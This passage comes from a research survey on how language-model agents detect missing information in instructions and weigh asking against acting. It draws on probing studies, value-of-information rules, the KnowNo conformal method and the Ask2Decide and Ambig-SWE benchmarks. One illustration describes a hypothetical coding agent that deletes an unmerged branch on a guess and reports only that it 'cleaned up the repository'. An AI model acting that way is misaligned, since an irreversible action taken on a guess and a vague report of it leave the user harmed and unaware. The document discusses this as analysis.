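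*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* had found a readable signal for unanswerable questions in mathematics. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, reproduced that result and then tested how far it extends. They trained probes on six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, reading the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used six datasets of about 600 questions each, half of them answerable, with two datasets for each kind of gap:

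- A mathematics problem leaves out information needed to solve it.
- A passage supplied with the question doesn't contain the answer.
- Nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?"

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In a harder test, each probe was trained on one dataset and applied unchanged to another. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematics sets in all six models, and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two sets with passages.

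Vocabulary can't easily explain these results. One mathematics set and one passage set consist of pairs of nearly identical items, one answerable and one unanswerable. The bag-of-words classifier scored 0.24 on the mathematics set and 0.48 on the passage set.

Probes transferred less reliably between different kinds of gap. A probe trained on one set of questions that nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. Models may represent unknowable answers separately from details the user has left out, or the probe may have learned to recognise where the questions came from. In both sets of unknowable questions, the answerable and unanswerable halves come from different sources, which let a bag-of-words classifier score 0.94 on each. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that the words could predict, the probe's transfer to mathematics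 rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, but they consider the question unresolved. Transfer between mathematics and passages also varied widely with the model and the layer probed.

A probe trained on incomplete mathematics problems can probably detect missing information in other mathematics problems, but it may not work on an instruction such as "delete the stale branch".

### Conversations that fill the gap gradually

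Users often supply information a piece at a time, so a detector also has to identify when there is enough. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one fact per turn, in random order. The tasks are school mathematics, short Python functions, and sentences that must include given facts. After each of the 1,661 user turns, a label shows whether the task is still underspecified.

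Probes trained on single questions failed here. They had worked best in the middle and late layers, but in three of the four models tested, they scored only 0.20 to 0.55 there. A score below 0.5 means the signal tends to point the wrong way. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe indicated that the user had said enough when they hadn't, typically one or two turns too early, so an agent that relied on it would stop asking questions too soon.

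Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93. But a task is more likely to be complete near the end of a conversation, and a predictor that used only how far through the conversation each turn came scored just as well. A live system couldn't use that predictor, because it wouldn't know the conversation's full length. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only conversations at the same turn, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.79. The hidden state contains the information, but a classifier that reads only the user's words recovers it about as well.

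### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Many papers report that language models "know more than they say". Whether they do depends largely on whether "saying" covers only the text a model writes or also the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Most of the information in those probabilities is lost when the model picks one token.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge.

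However, the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well, at 0.89. The model favoured "yes" for every conclusion, but usually more strongly for the valid ones. If "yes" leads by 6 points for a valid conclusion and by 4 for an invalid one, the model answers "yes" to both, but a cutoff of 5 would classify both correctly. Adjusting this cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's hidden states. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores.

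Other recent work also finds small gains from hidden states when the comparison includes the model's output probabilities or other easily obtained cues. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output improved the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.002 to 0.06. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over baselines such as the question's category.

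Papers that report larger gains from hidden states often compare them with the model's text. Probes in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) beat models' stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 AUROC in two of three subject areas. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model fitted to the hidden states often estimated statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately than the model's written answers. These findings are compatible with the sceptical ones because text can omit much of the information in the model's probabilities, even if the hidden states add little to those probabilities.

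A result in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the others. The researchers took the average difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then selected the candidate answer that lay furthest in that direction. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, accuracy in five models rose from 29–40% to 72–81%. The baseline scored each answer by how probable its wording was after the question, without showing the model the alternatives, so some of the gain may reflect a poor way of asking. The same group's October 2026 paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* and treats TruthfulQA as the exception.

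That work tested whether answers to benchmark questions are correct, not whether a question lacks information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model doesn't have to represent. But whether a mathematics problem omits a quantity depends only on the problem, so a model could work it out without outside facts. Doubts about whether models have hidden knowledge of correctness therefore don't automatically apply to missing information.

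A direct test would be to ask the model whether the question can be answered as it stands, then compare its scores for "yes" and "no" with the probe's estimate. Kamiński and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they report a similar one. They compared a one-line prompt about when to abstain with a gate they built, which makes the model abstain whenever the probe's estimate passes a threshold. The models responded correctly to 32–43% of single questions with neither, 52–61% with the gate, and 58–66% with the prompt.

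The comparison slightly disadvantages the probe, which was tested on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on. In the two models where Kamiński and colleagues examined this, the gate fired on nearly every mathematics problem and on none of the questions from one passage set. Still, the prompt's success suggests that models can report many of these gaps when told to, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a system prompt increased abstention.

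### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kamiński and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their results as evidence that the information can be decoded, not that it affects behaviour.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) both probed models and intervened on them in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. They trained probes to separate ambiguous questions from clarified versions of the same questions, using AmbigQA and SituatedQA, a dataset of questions that depend on a time or place. The probes were 91% to 97% accurate. They then looked for the individual numbers in the hidden state, which they call neurons, that contributed most. One neuron in Mistral 7B, one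 in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for 89% to 97% accuracy. When the same models were prompted to identify ambiguous questions, they were 47% to 60% accurate.

Next, Zhang and colleagues used a technique called steering, changing the values of these neurons while the models processed ambiguous questions that the models had always answered outright before. The table shows how often the models then abstained.

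| Model | Neurons steered | AmbigQA | SituatedQA | Whole hidden state, AmbigQA | Whole hidden state, SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0% | 23.8% | 68.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0% | 50.4% | 62.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 53.6% | 56.8% |

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17% to 56% of the ambiguous questions on which they had previously abstained.

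These neurons clearly affect whether a model answers, but it is less clear whether they represent ambiguity. The steering direction came from comparing ambiguous questions the model had declined to answer with clear questions, so it may partly encode a general reluctance to answer. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, no steered model responds with a clarifying question. Gemma, asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, replies that it lacks real-time information. The language model judging the replies had instructions to count such refusals as acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether steering makes the models refuse clear questions.

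The neurons might even be measuring the length of the question. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already found that the one in Mistral 7B, number 2070 in the hidden state, takes enormous values at a few tokens, such as the first token and punctuation marks, and that these values stay almost constant whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues averaged each neuron over all the tokens in a question, so a longer question would lower the average. If the value were 300 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, the average would be about 30 for a question of ten tokens and 20 for one of fifteen. The clarified questions are usually longer, because people made them by adding details.

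This explanation is a conjecture, but Zhang and colleagues report no check on length that would rule it out. Their classifiers correctly labelled 89% to 98% of a separate set of mostly clear trivia questions. Trivia questions also tend to be long, so length could explain that result too.

The steering results have a similar problem. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing the huge activation values in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with their averages hardly affected how well the models predicted text, while setting them to zero ruined it. These values therefore seem to carry little information about the specific input, but the models depend on them, so changing one could alter a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Steering other neurons by the same amount, and comparing questions of equal length, would help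 to show whether this explains the steering results.

Even a signal that does track ambiguity might not reveal missing information. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small language models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which invented words replaced pairs of real ones. Some invented words had two unrelated meanings, while others were general terms, such as "papango" for both mango and papaya. The activations in the middle layers moved towards one meaning of an ambiguous word when the sentence made clear that it applied, but the activations for the general term hardly moved when the sentence named the specific fruit.

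Regneri and colleagues suggest that the two fruits may be too similar for their measure to distinguish, or that a model leaves a term general when nothing later depends on the details. The study used tiny models reading single words, not instructions, and a general word differs from a missing fact. Still, the result is a reason to test a probe on both ambiguity and missing information instead of assuming one signal covers both.

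### Asking a question when the probe fires

Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether using the signal improves conversations. The model had to ask one clarifying question whenever a probe trained on other conversations gave at least a 50% probability that information was missing. A simulated user replied with one of the facts it had not yet revealed. The table shows how often four models ended the conversation with a correct result.

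| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Ask when the probe fires | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Ask when the true label is "underspecified" | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Ask at random, as often as the probe does | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Ask until the user has revealed everything | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
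| Repeat all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe detected missing information well. When it fired, information was missing 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for random timing, and it caught 68% to 90% of the underspecified turns. Replacing it with the true labels would have raised success by at most 8 percentage points. Yet it clearly beat ordinary generation in only two models. It made Qwen worse, and its small gain with Ministral could be due to chance.

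Even with perfect detection, Qwen did worse than with ordinary generation. Kamiński and colleagues therefore conclude that the remaining gap lies mostly in how models use a clarification, not in detecting that they need one. The last row of the table supports this conclusion, since giving the model all the information again often helped more than well-timed questions. The researchers don't recommend using their gates as a safeguard.

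This conclusion is convincing for these conversations, but late detection does unusually little harm in them. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. The probe fired on the first two turns, and the model asked sensible questions about the number per tray and the price. On the third turn, the probe failed to detect that information was still missing, and the model calculated $144 because the user hadn't yet mentioned the donation. The user then mentioned it anyway, and the model corrected its answer to $108.

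Conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, within 4 points. A coding agent that deletes the unmerged branch on the third turn may not get a chance to correct itself, so detecting the missing information in time could matter much more in that case. Kamiński and colleagues also tried a threshold that included a penalty for asking questions, but they used the same penalties for every task, and it did no better overall than the original threshold.

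## Deciding whether to infer, ask or act

Almost every instruction leaves something out. "Delete the stale branch" doesn't specify the repository, when to delete the branch, or whether the user wants a report afterwards. An agent that asked about all of this would take more effort to use than it saved. If the user has only one repository open, they presumably mean that one and want the branch deleted now. Before asking about a gap, the agent therefore has to consider whether it can fill the gap from context and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

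### Inferring the goal from how the user expressed it

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners infer more than a speaker's words literally mean. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a program synthesizer that makes similar inferences. An ordinary synthesizer may return any program that fits the user's examples, but this one also takes into account why a sensible user would have chosen those examples over others.

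They explain the method with a row of four cells. The user has in mind an unbroken run of filled cells, and there are ten such runs. Suppose the user reveals that the second and third cells are filled. Four runs fit: those two cells alone, the first three cells, the last three, and the whole row. Most people would guess the first of these, because the user seems to be marking the ends of the run. The synthesizer reaches the same conclusion in three steps:

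1. A literal listener gives every run that fits the examples the same probability, here 25%.
2. A model of the speaker chooses each example in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the right run.
3. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker, and favours the runs for which the speaker would have been most likely to give these examples.

Revealing that the first cell is filled leaves four of the ten runs possible, while revealing that the second is filled leaves six. Someone who wanted the whole row would therefore have done better to reveal the first cell than the second, so the pragmatic listener lowers the probability of the whole row to 19% and raises that of the two-cell run to 31%.

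The shift is modest in this tiny example, but it made a clear difference when 48 people tried to get the synthesizer to reproduce patterns on a 7 × 7 grid, with 17,976 possible programs. They needed 2.8 fewer examples per pattern with the pragmatic version than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic version easier to work with. Some said they marked only the corners of a pattern for the pragmatic version, but also had to show the literal one which squares outside the pattern were empty.

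Suppose, as before, that users type "delete the stale branch" 90% of the time when they want the merged branch deleted and 60% of the time when they want the unmerged one deleted. If the merged branch was six times as likely to be the target before the user typed this, the wording raises the odds to 6 × 0.9/0.6, or 9 to 1. The agent can then infer that the user means the merged branch, with a 10% chance of being wrong.

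### What a prior adds, and whom it fails

Mathematicians deal with ill-posed problems in a related way. They add a preference among the solutions, a technique called regularization. Among the infinitely many solutions of *x* + *y* = 2, for example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 gives the smallest value of *x*² + *y*². In general, the method looks for the solution θ that minimises

misfit(θ, data) + λ*R*(θ),

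where *R* penalises unwanted solutions and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In probability terms, the penalty acts as a prior, a judgment about which solutions are likely before the data arrive.

The preference produces a unique answer, but not necessarily the right one. Minimising *x*² + 4*y*² instead gives *x* = 1.6 and *y* = 0.4, which also satisfies the equation. Similarly, an agent with a strong prior can settle on one goal even when the instruction allows several.

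Pu and colleagues describe how such a preference went wrong in an earlier synthesizer. Given the example "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman", a program could print "Mr" every time, but the synthesizer penalized fixed text. Its program therefore took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Pragmatic inference is also a bias, but it comes from what else the user could have said, so nobody has to guess which programs people like. In a simulation, it needed slightly fewer examples than a hand-made prior (3.3 against 3.8).

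In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) argue that models should be good at inferring the task, because everyday users want to set tasks as they come up, without perfecting the wording, and because even a careful specification of complex work will miss something that matters. In their test, a model labels sentences X or Y. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and the label may depend on either. One example of each label can leave both rules possible, and further examples gradually make clear which one applies.

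Across twenty examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which newer models have long since surpassed, was better at identifying the right rule than the human participants but worse than an ideal learner. Training an older model on only 272 ambiguous examples closed its gap with text-davinci-002, while training it on unambiguous versions of the same examples didn't help. Models can evidently learn to combine clues about a task. But this test supplies clues until only one rule fits, whereas a user who types a single instruction may provide no more.

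When there are too few clues to the user's goal, the agent's inference depends on its prior, and a prior fitted to the average user fails unusual users. If 90% of users who type "delete the stale branch" mean the merged branch, an agent that always assumes so will be wrong every time for the other 10%. It may repeatedly misread a user who regularly abandons experiments. Kobalczyk and colleagues gave all their candidates equal weight for this reason.

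Tamkin and colleagues observed that people also relied on a strong prior. When the rule was whether a sentence contained a negation, participants labeled every sentence correctly even though the instruction didn't state the rule. The same prior would not have helped if the rule had been whether the sentence contained a proper noun, the other feature in those sentences.

### When a question is worth its cost

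Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a question, including the user's time and the delay. If the agent acts now, it loses *pL* on average. If it asks, and the reply settles the matter, it loses only *c*. So it should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of deleting the wrong branch. The loss from that mistake is 100 if the deletion is permanent and 5 if the user can undo it, while the loss from asking a question is 2.

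| | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 2 | Ask |
| Deletion the user can undo | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 2 | Act |

The instruction is equally open in both cases, but the right response differs. The agent should ask before a permanent deletion if the chance of a mistake exceeds 2%, but before one the user can undo only if it exceeds 40%. The agent can often lower *L*. Saving a copy of the branch first adds 0.1 to the expected loss but brings the total down to about 0.6, which is lower than for either asking or deleting outright.

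Not every reply settles the matter, so the full rule counts only the loss that a reply would avoid. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the value of a question *q* as

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) max EU(*a* | *y*) − max EU(*a*),

where *y* runs over the possible replies, EU(*a*) is the expected value of an action *a*, and each maximum is over the available actions. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts. If half the replies to the question about the permanent deletion were too vague to help, the question would be worth 5 instead of 10, still more than its cost of 2.

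Unlike the information gain that Kobalczyk and colleagues use to choose questions, this measure assigns no value to a question if no possible reply would change the action.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this rule to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and adds that the value of a question should depend on when in a task the agent asks it. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a program that estimated the probability that someone reading an email would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends that uncertain systems in general do less, but do it correctly.

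People seem to follow the rule roughly. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, list only the kind that the customer probably wants, or ask. A short list of the right kind is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 − δ because it takes effort. If the chance of guessing the wrong kind is ε, guessing loses ε on average and listing everything loses δ, so the better choice without asking loses the smaller of the two. Asking is therefore worth little unless guessing is risky and listing everything takes a lot of effort.

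In an experiment with 125 people, uncertainty about what the customer wanted led people to ask more questions when the menu was long. When it was short, they tended to list everything instead. A second experiment used requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask on a 100-point scale. Adding a second option raised their ratings by about 20 points, and adding a third hardly raised them further. Making a mistake more serious, for example breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. Current agents also respond only weakly to the stakes.

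### Acting first and letting the user correct

Acting can also reveal what the user wants, because a user who sees the wrong result may say so. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want and estimate how likely each is. It then simulates two options. The agent can ask, get a reply and act, or it can act at once and, if users can respond, get a correction and act again. The agent chooses the option with the higher net value.

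REVOIR was tested on ambiguous factual questions, with and without corrections from a simulated user. In a comparison using a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it than when the user could not, while the other methods needed more. Reasoning models without REVOIR's calculation asked for very few clarifications at reasoning settings above low, apparently because they spent the extra reasoning on the answer itself.

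In a second test, an agent prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR.

Some mistakes are easy to correct, such as a deletion that the user can undo, but only if the user notices them in time. If an agent deletes an unmerged branch and reports that it has "cleaned up the repository", the user may not find out for weeks. The case for acting first is therefore much stronger when the agent tells the user what it assumed.

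### When the probability is wrong

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Suppose the true chance of deleting the wrong branch is 10%, but the agent puts it at 1%. The expected loss from a permanent deletion then appears to be 1, less than the loss from asking a question, so the agent deletes the branch even though the true expected loss is 10. If the agent estimates *p* from ten sampled plans and all ten delete the merged branch, it may conclude that *p* is zero and not ask, however large the possible loss.

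Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping, flight booking and two guessing games, in which a correct guess earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule matched or beat the best of several simpler methods, even though the researchers had tuned those methods for each condition. One of the simpler methods asks questions until the model's confidence passes a threshold, but the best threshold changes with the penalty for each question. In the guessing games with Gemini, the best threshold fell from 0.9 when the penalty was low to 0.5 when it was 0.10 per question.

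The rule did worst when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 per question, the Gemini agent that used it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking, so this one probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, which is worrying because the diagnoses had higher stakes.

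### KnowNo and what its guarantee covers

One way to handle unreliable probabilities is to check them against cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that take spoken or written instructions, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Its system, KnowNo, might be told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

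In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The cutoff comes from scenarios in which the researchers know the correct option. Suppose there are nine, and the kept set should contain the correct option 80% of the time. The model's probabilities for the correct options, from highest to lowest, are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. With *N* scenarios and a permitted failure rate ε, the cutoff is the value in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here ε is 0.2, so the cutoff is the eighth value, 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks because both are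 above the cutoff. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot acts.

This works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the other nine. The probability of its correct option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being in the top eight and passing the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model is often confidently wrong, the correct options get low probabilities, the cutoff falls, and the robot asks more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

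The exact guarantee is that the robot will complete at least a chosen share of new tasks, 1 − ε. With the 400 scenarios and stricter cutoff that Ren and colleagues used, this holds with 99% probability over the choice of those scenarios. It depends on several conditions:

- New tasks must come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. A cutoff set on kitchen tasks guarantees nothing about code repositories.
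- The person must answer correctly when the robot asks.
- The basic version assumes that each scenario has a single correct option, though an extension allows several.
- For tasks with several steps, the calibration has to cover whole sequences. KnowNo uses the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct step anywhere in the sequence.

The last condition matters for agents because a task with ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, succeeds only about 60% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that better calibration of single steps doesn't guarantee calibration of the whole task.

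Even when every condition holds, KnowNo's guarantee is an average over tasks. If one instruction in ten is underdetermined, an agent could get all of those wrong and still complete 90% of its tasks. KnowNo also allows the same failure rate whether a mistake would spill a drink or start a fire in the microwave, so it doesn't replace the rule of weighing a question against the loss it would avoid. And because its cutoff applies to the model's probabilities, it may ask about a clear instruction that is hard for the model.

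An agent that asks in 80% of cases and acts alone in the other 20% could meet a guarantee of 90% task completion even if it is wrong in half the cases where it acts alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), a later paper, instead limits the error rate among the answers a system chooses to give, which is closer to what a user who receives no question needs to know.

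*Conf-Gen* (2026) uses conformal methods to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions before it answers. A language model's rating of the question's ambiguity determines what counts as enough, so the guarantee does not cover ambiguities that the rating misses. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) takes its confidence score from the model's internal representations. It notes that a finite sample of answers may contain no acceptable one, a problem KnowNo handles with its fifth option.

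### Ask2Decide: finding the facts that matter

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) points out that a model that decides to ask still has to find a useful question, use the reply and stop asking at the right point. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures the first of these skills with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses.

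The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that the records lack, such as that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. An optimization program works out how much each fact matters. It looks for the plan that does least badly whether or not the fact holds, and takes that plan's larger loss as the fact's regret:

Δ = min over plans of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact).

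This has the same form as Lazzati and Metelli's uninformativeness. If Δ is zero, the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so by the sufficiency criterion the agent doesn't need to know the fact to choose its plan.

A fact can affect the result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the correct price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is zero. The correct price of maltose does change the best blend, with a regret of 0.093 on a scale where 1 means a plan that can't be carried out.

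The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride does not change the best plan if the agent knows only the records, but not knowing the limit results in a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows all the other hidden facts.

Many of the facts that change the best plan have what Tang and colleagues call a twin, a similar fact about something else that leaves the best plan unchanged. For example, one vehicle's early return might change the routes, while another's might not. An agent that asks about everything will uncover both kinds equally often. The table shows the share of each kind that the operator had disclosed before the agent submitted its first plan.

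| Model | Relevant facts, all tasks | Twins, all tasks | Relevant facts, 17 large tasks | Twins, 17 large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This slight preference for relevant facts disappeared on the large tasks, although GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions there (11 per task) than on the smaller ones.

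Missing information caused most of the failures. When the agents had to ask for the hidden facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.60 when it had to ask and 0.03 when it had the facts, so it could solve the problems but didn't obtain the information it needed.

The tasks are harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific things, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. Without this rule, one general question could reveal every fact, and the test would no longer show whether an agent knows what matters. But "Any other constraints?" is a sensible question, and a real dispatcher would probably answer it. The agents could have used their optimization software to choose questions, by checking whether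 the best plan would change if a particular vehicle had to return early. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that does this.

Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, and these revisions fixed many of the failures. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. A test that scored only the final plan would therefore give agents credit for trial and error, which doesn't help when the first action permanently deletes something.

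Recovery also depends on what users say when they reject a plan. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. When a language model with an ordinary prompt played the operator, only 7% of its replies to wrong plans left out that fact.

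This is a reason to be cautious about results that rely on simulated corrections, including REVOIR's, though it may not matter much on small problems. On the 22 tasks that people took part in, 7.6% of final plans were still impossible to carry out when the operators were human, compared with 6.1% when the operator was simulated. "Not that one" is as good as a full answer when a repository has two stale branches, but it rules out only one branch when there are ten.

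## Whether agents notice gaps and ask, and what changes that

An agent can decide whether a question is worth asking only if it notices that something is missing. To test whether agents notice, researchers remove some information from a task that an agent can already complete and give the agent a way to ask for it. A language model usually plays the user and answers the agent's questions using the full version of the task.

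For example, the full request might be "delete the branch old-login, which is already merged", and the shortened one "delete the stale branch". If the agent succeeds less often with the shortened request, the missing information mattered. If its success rate recovers when it can ask questions, it probably noticed the gap, asked a useful question and used the reply.

This comparison doesn't show whether the agent can tell complete requests from incomplete ones, because an agent that asked about everything would also do well on the shortened tasks. To measure that, researchers also have to let the agent ask about complete tasks and count how often it does. Most studies don't count these false alarms.

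### Software reports with the details removed

One study that does count them is *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which uses SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 software projects. An agent has to fix each problem, and hidden tests check the fix. People had already screened the reports for missing information. For the study, GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each report, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail, especially code and error messages.

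In the detection experiment, each agent received either the full report or the short one, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check that it had everything it needed before proceeding, and the strong one told it asking questions was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent asked questions, first for short reports and then for full ones.

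| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Without any instruction about questions, the models almost never asked. When instructions encouraged questions, only the two Claude Sonnet models became clearly better at telling full reports from short ones. Sonnet 4 did best with the strong instruction, responding correctly to 89% of the reports, and Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate one, at 84%. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask far more often, but it asked about full reports as often as about short ones. DeepSeek asked less the more strongly the instruction encouraged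 it, and Qwen never asked.

The short reports are easy to recognise because they contain little code and few error messages, so an agent could do well by reacting to their style. Real incomplete reports usually keep more technical detail. The Sonnet models' results are therefore weak evidence that they would notice a single missing fact in an otherwise detailed request. On the other hand, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, which penalises an agent that investigates first and asks later.

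In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask about the short reports. Every model then solved more of them, with relative gains of up to 74%. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, while DeepSeek reached 59% and Llama 54%.

The quality of the questions explains part of this difference. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen asked six and got about as much new information, but it could have found some of the answers in the code. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and got the least information. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that a user might not know.

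Agents also differed in how well they used the replies. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched for the files anyway. Kamiński and colleagues likewise found that models often fail to use a clarification well even when they ask for it at the right time.

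### What questions recover

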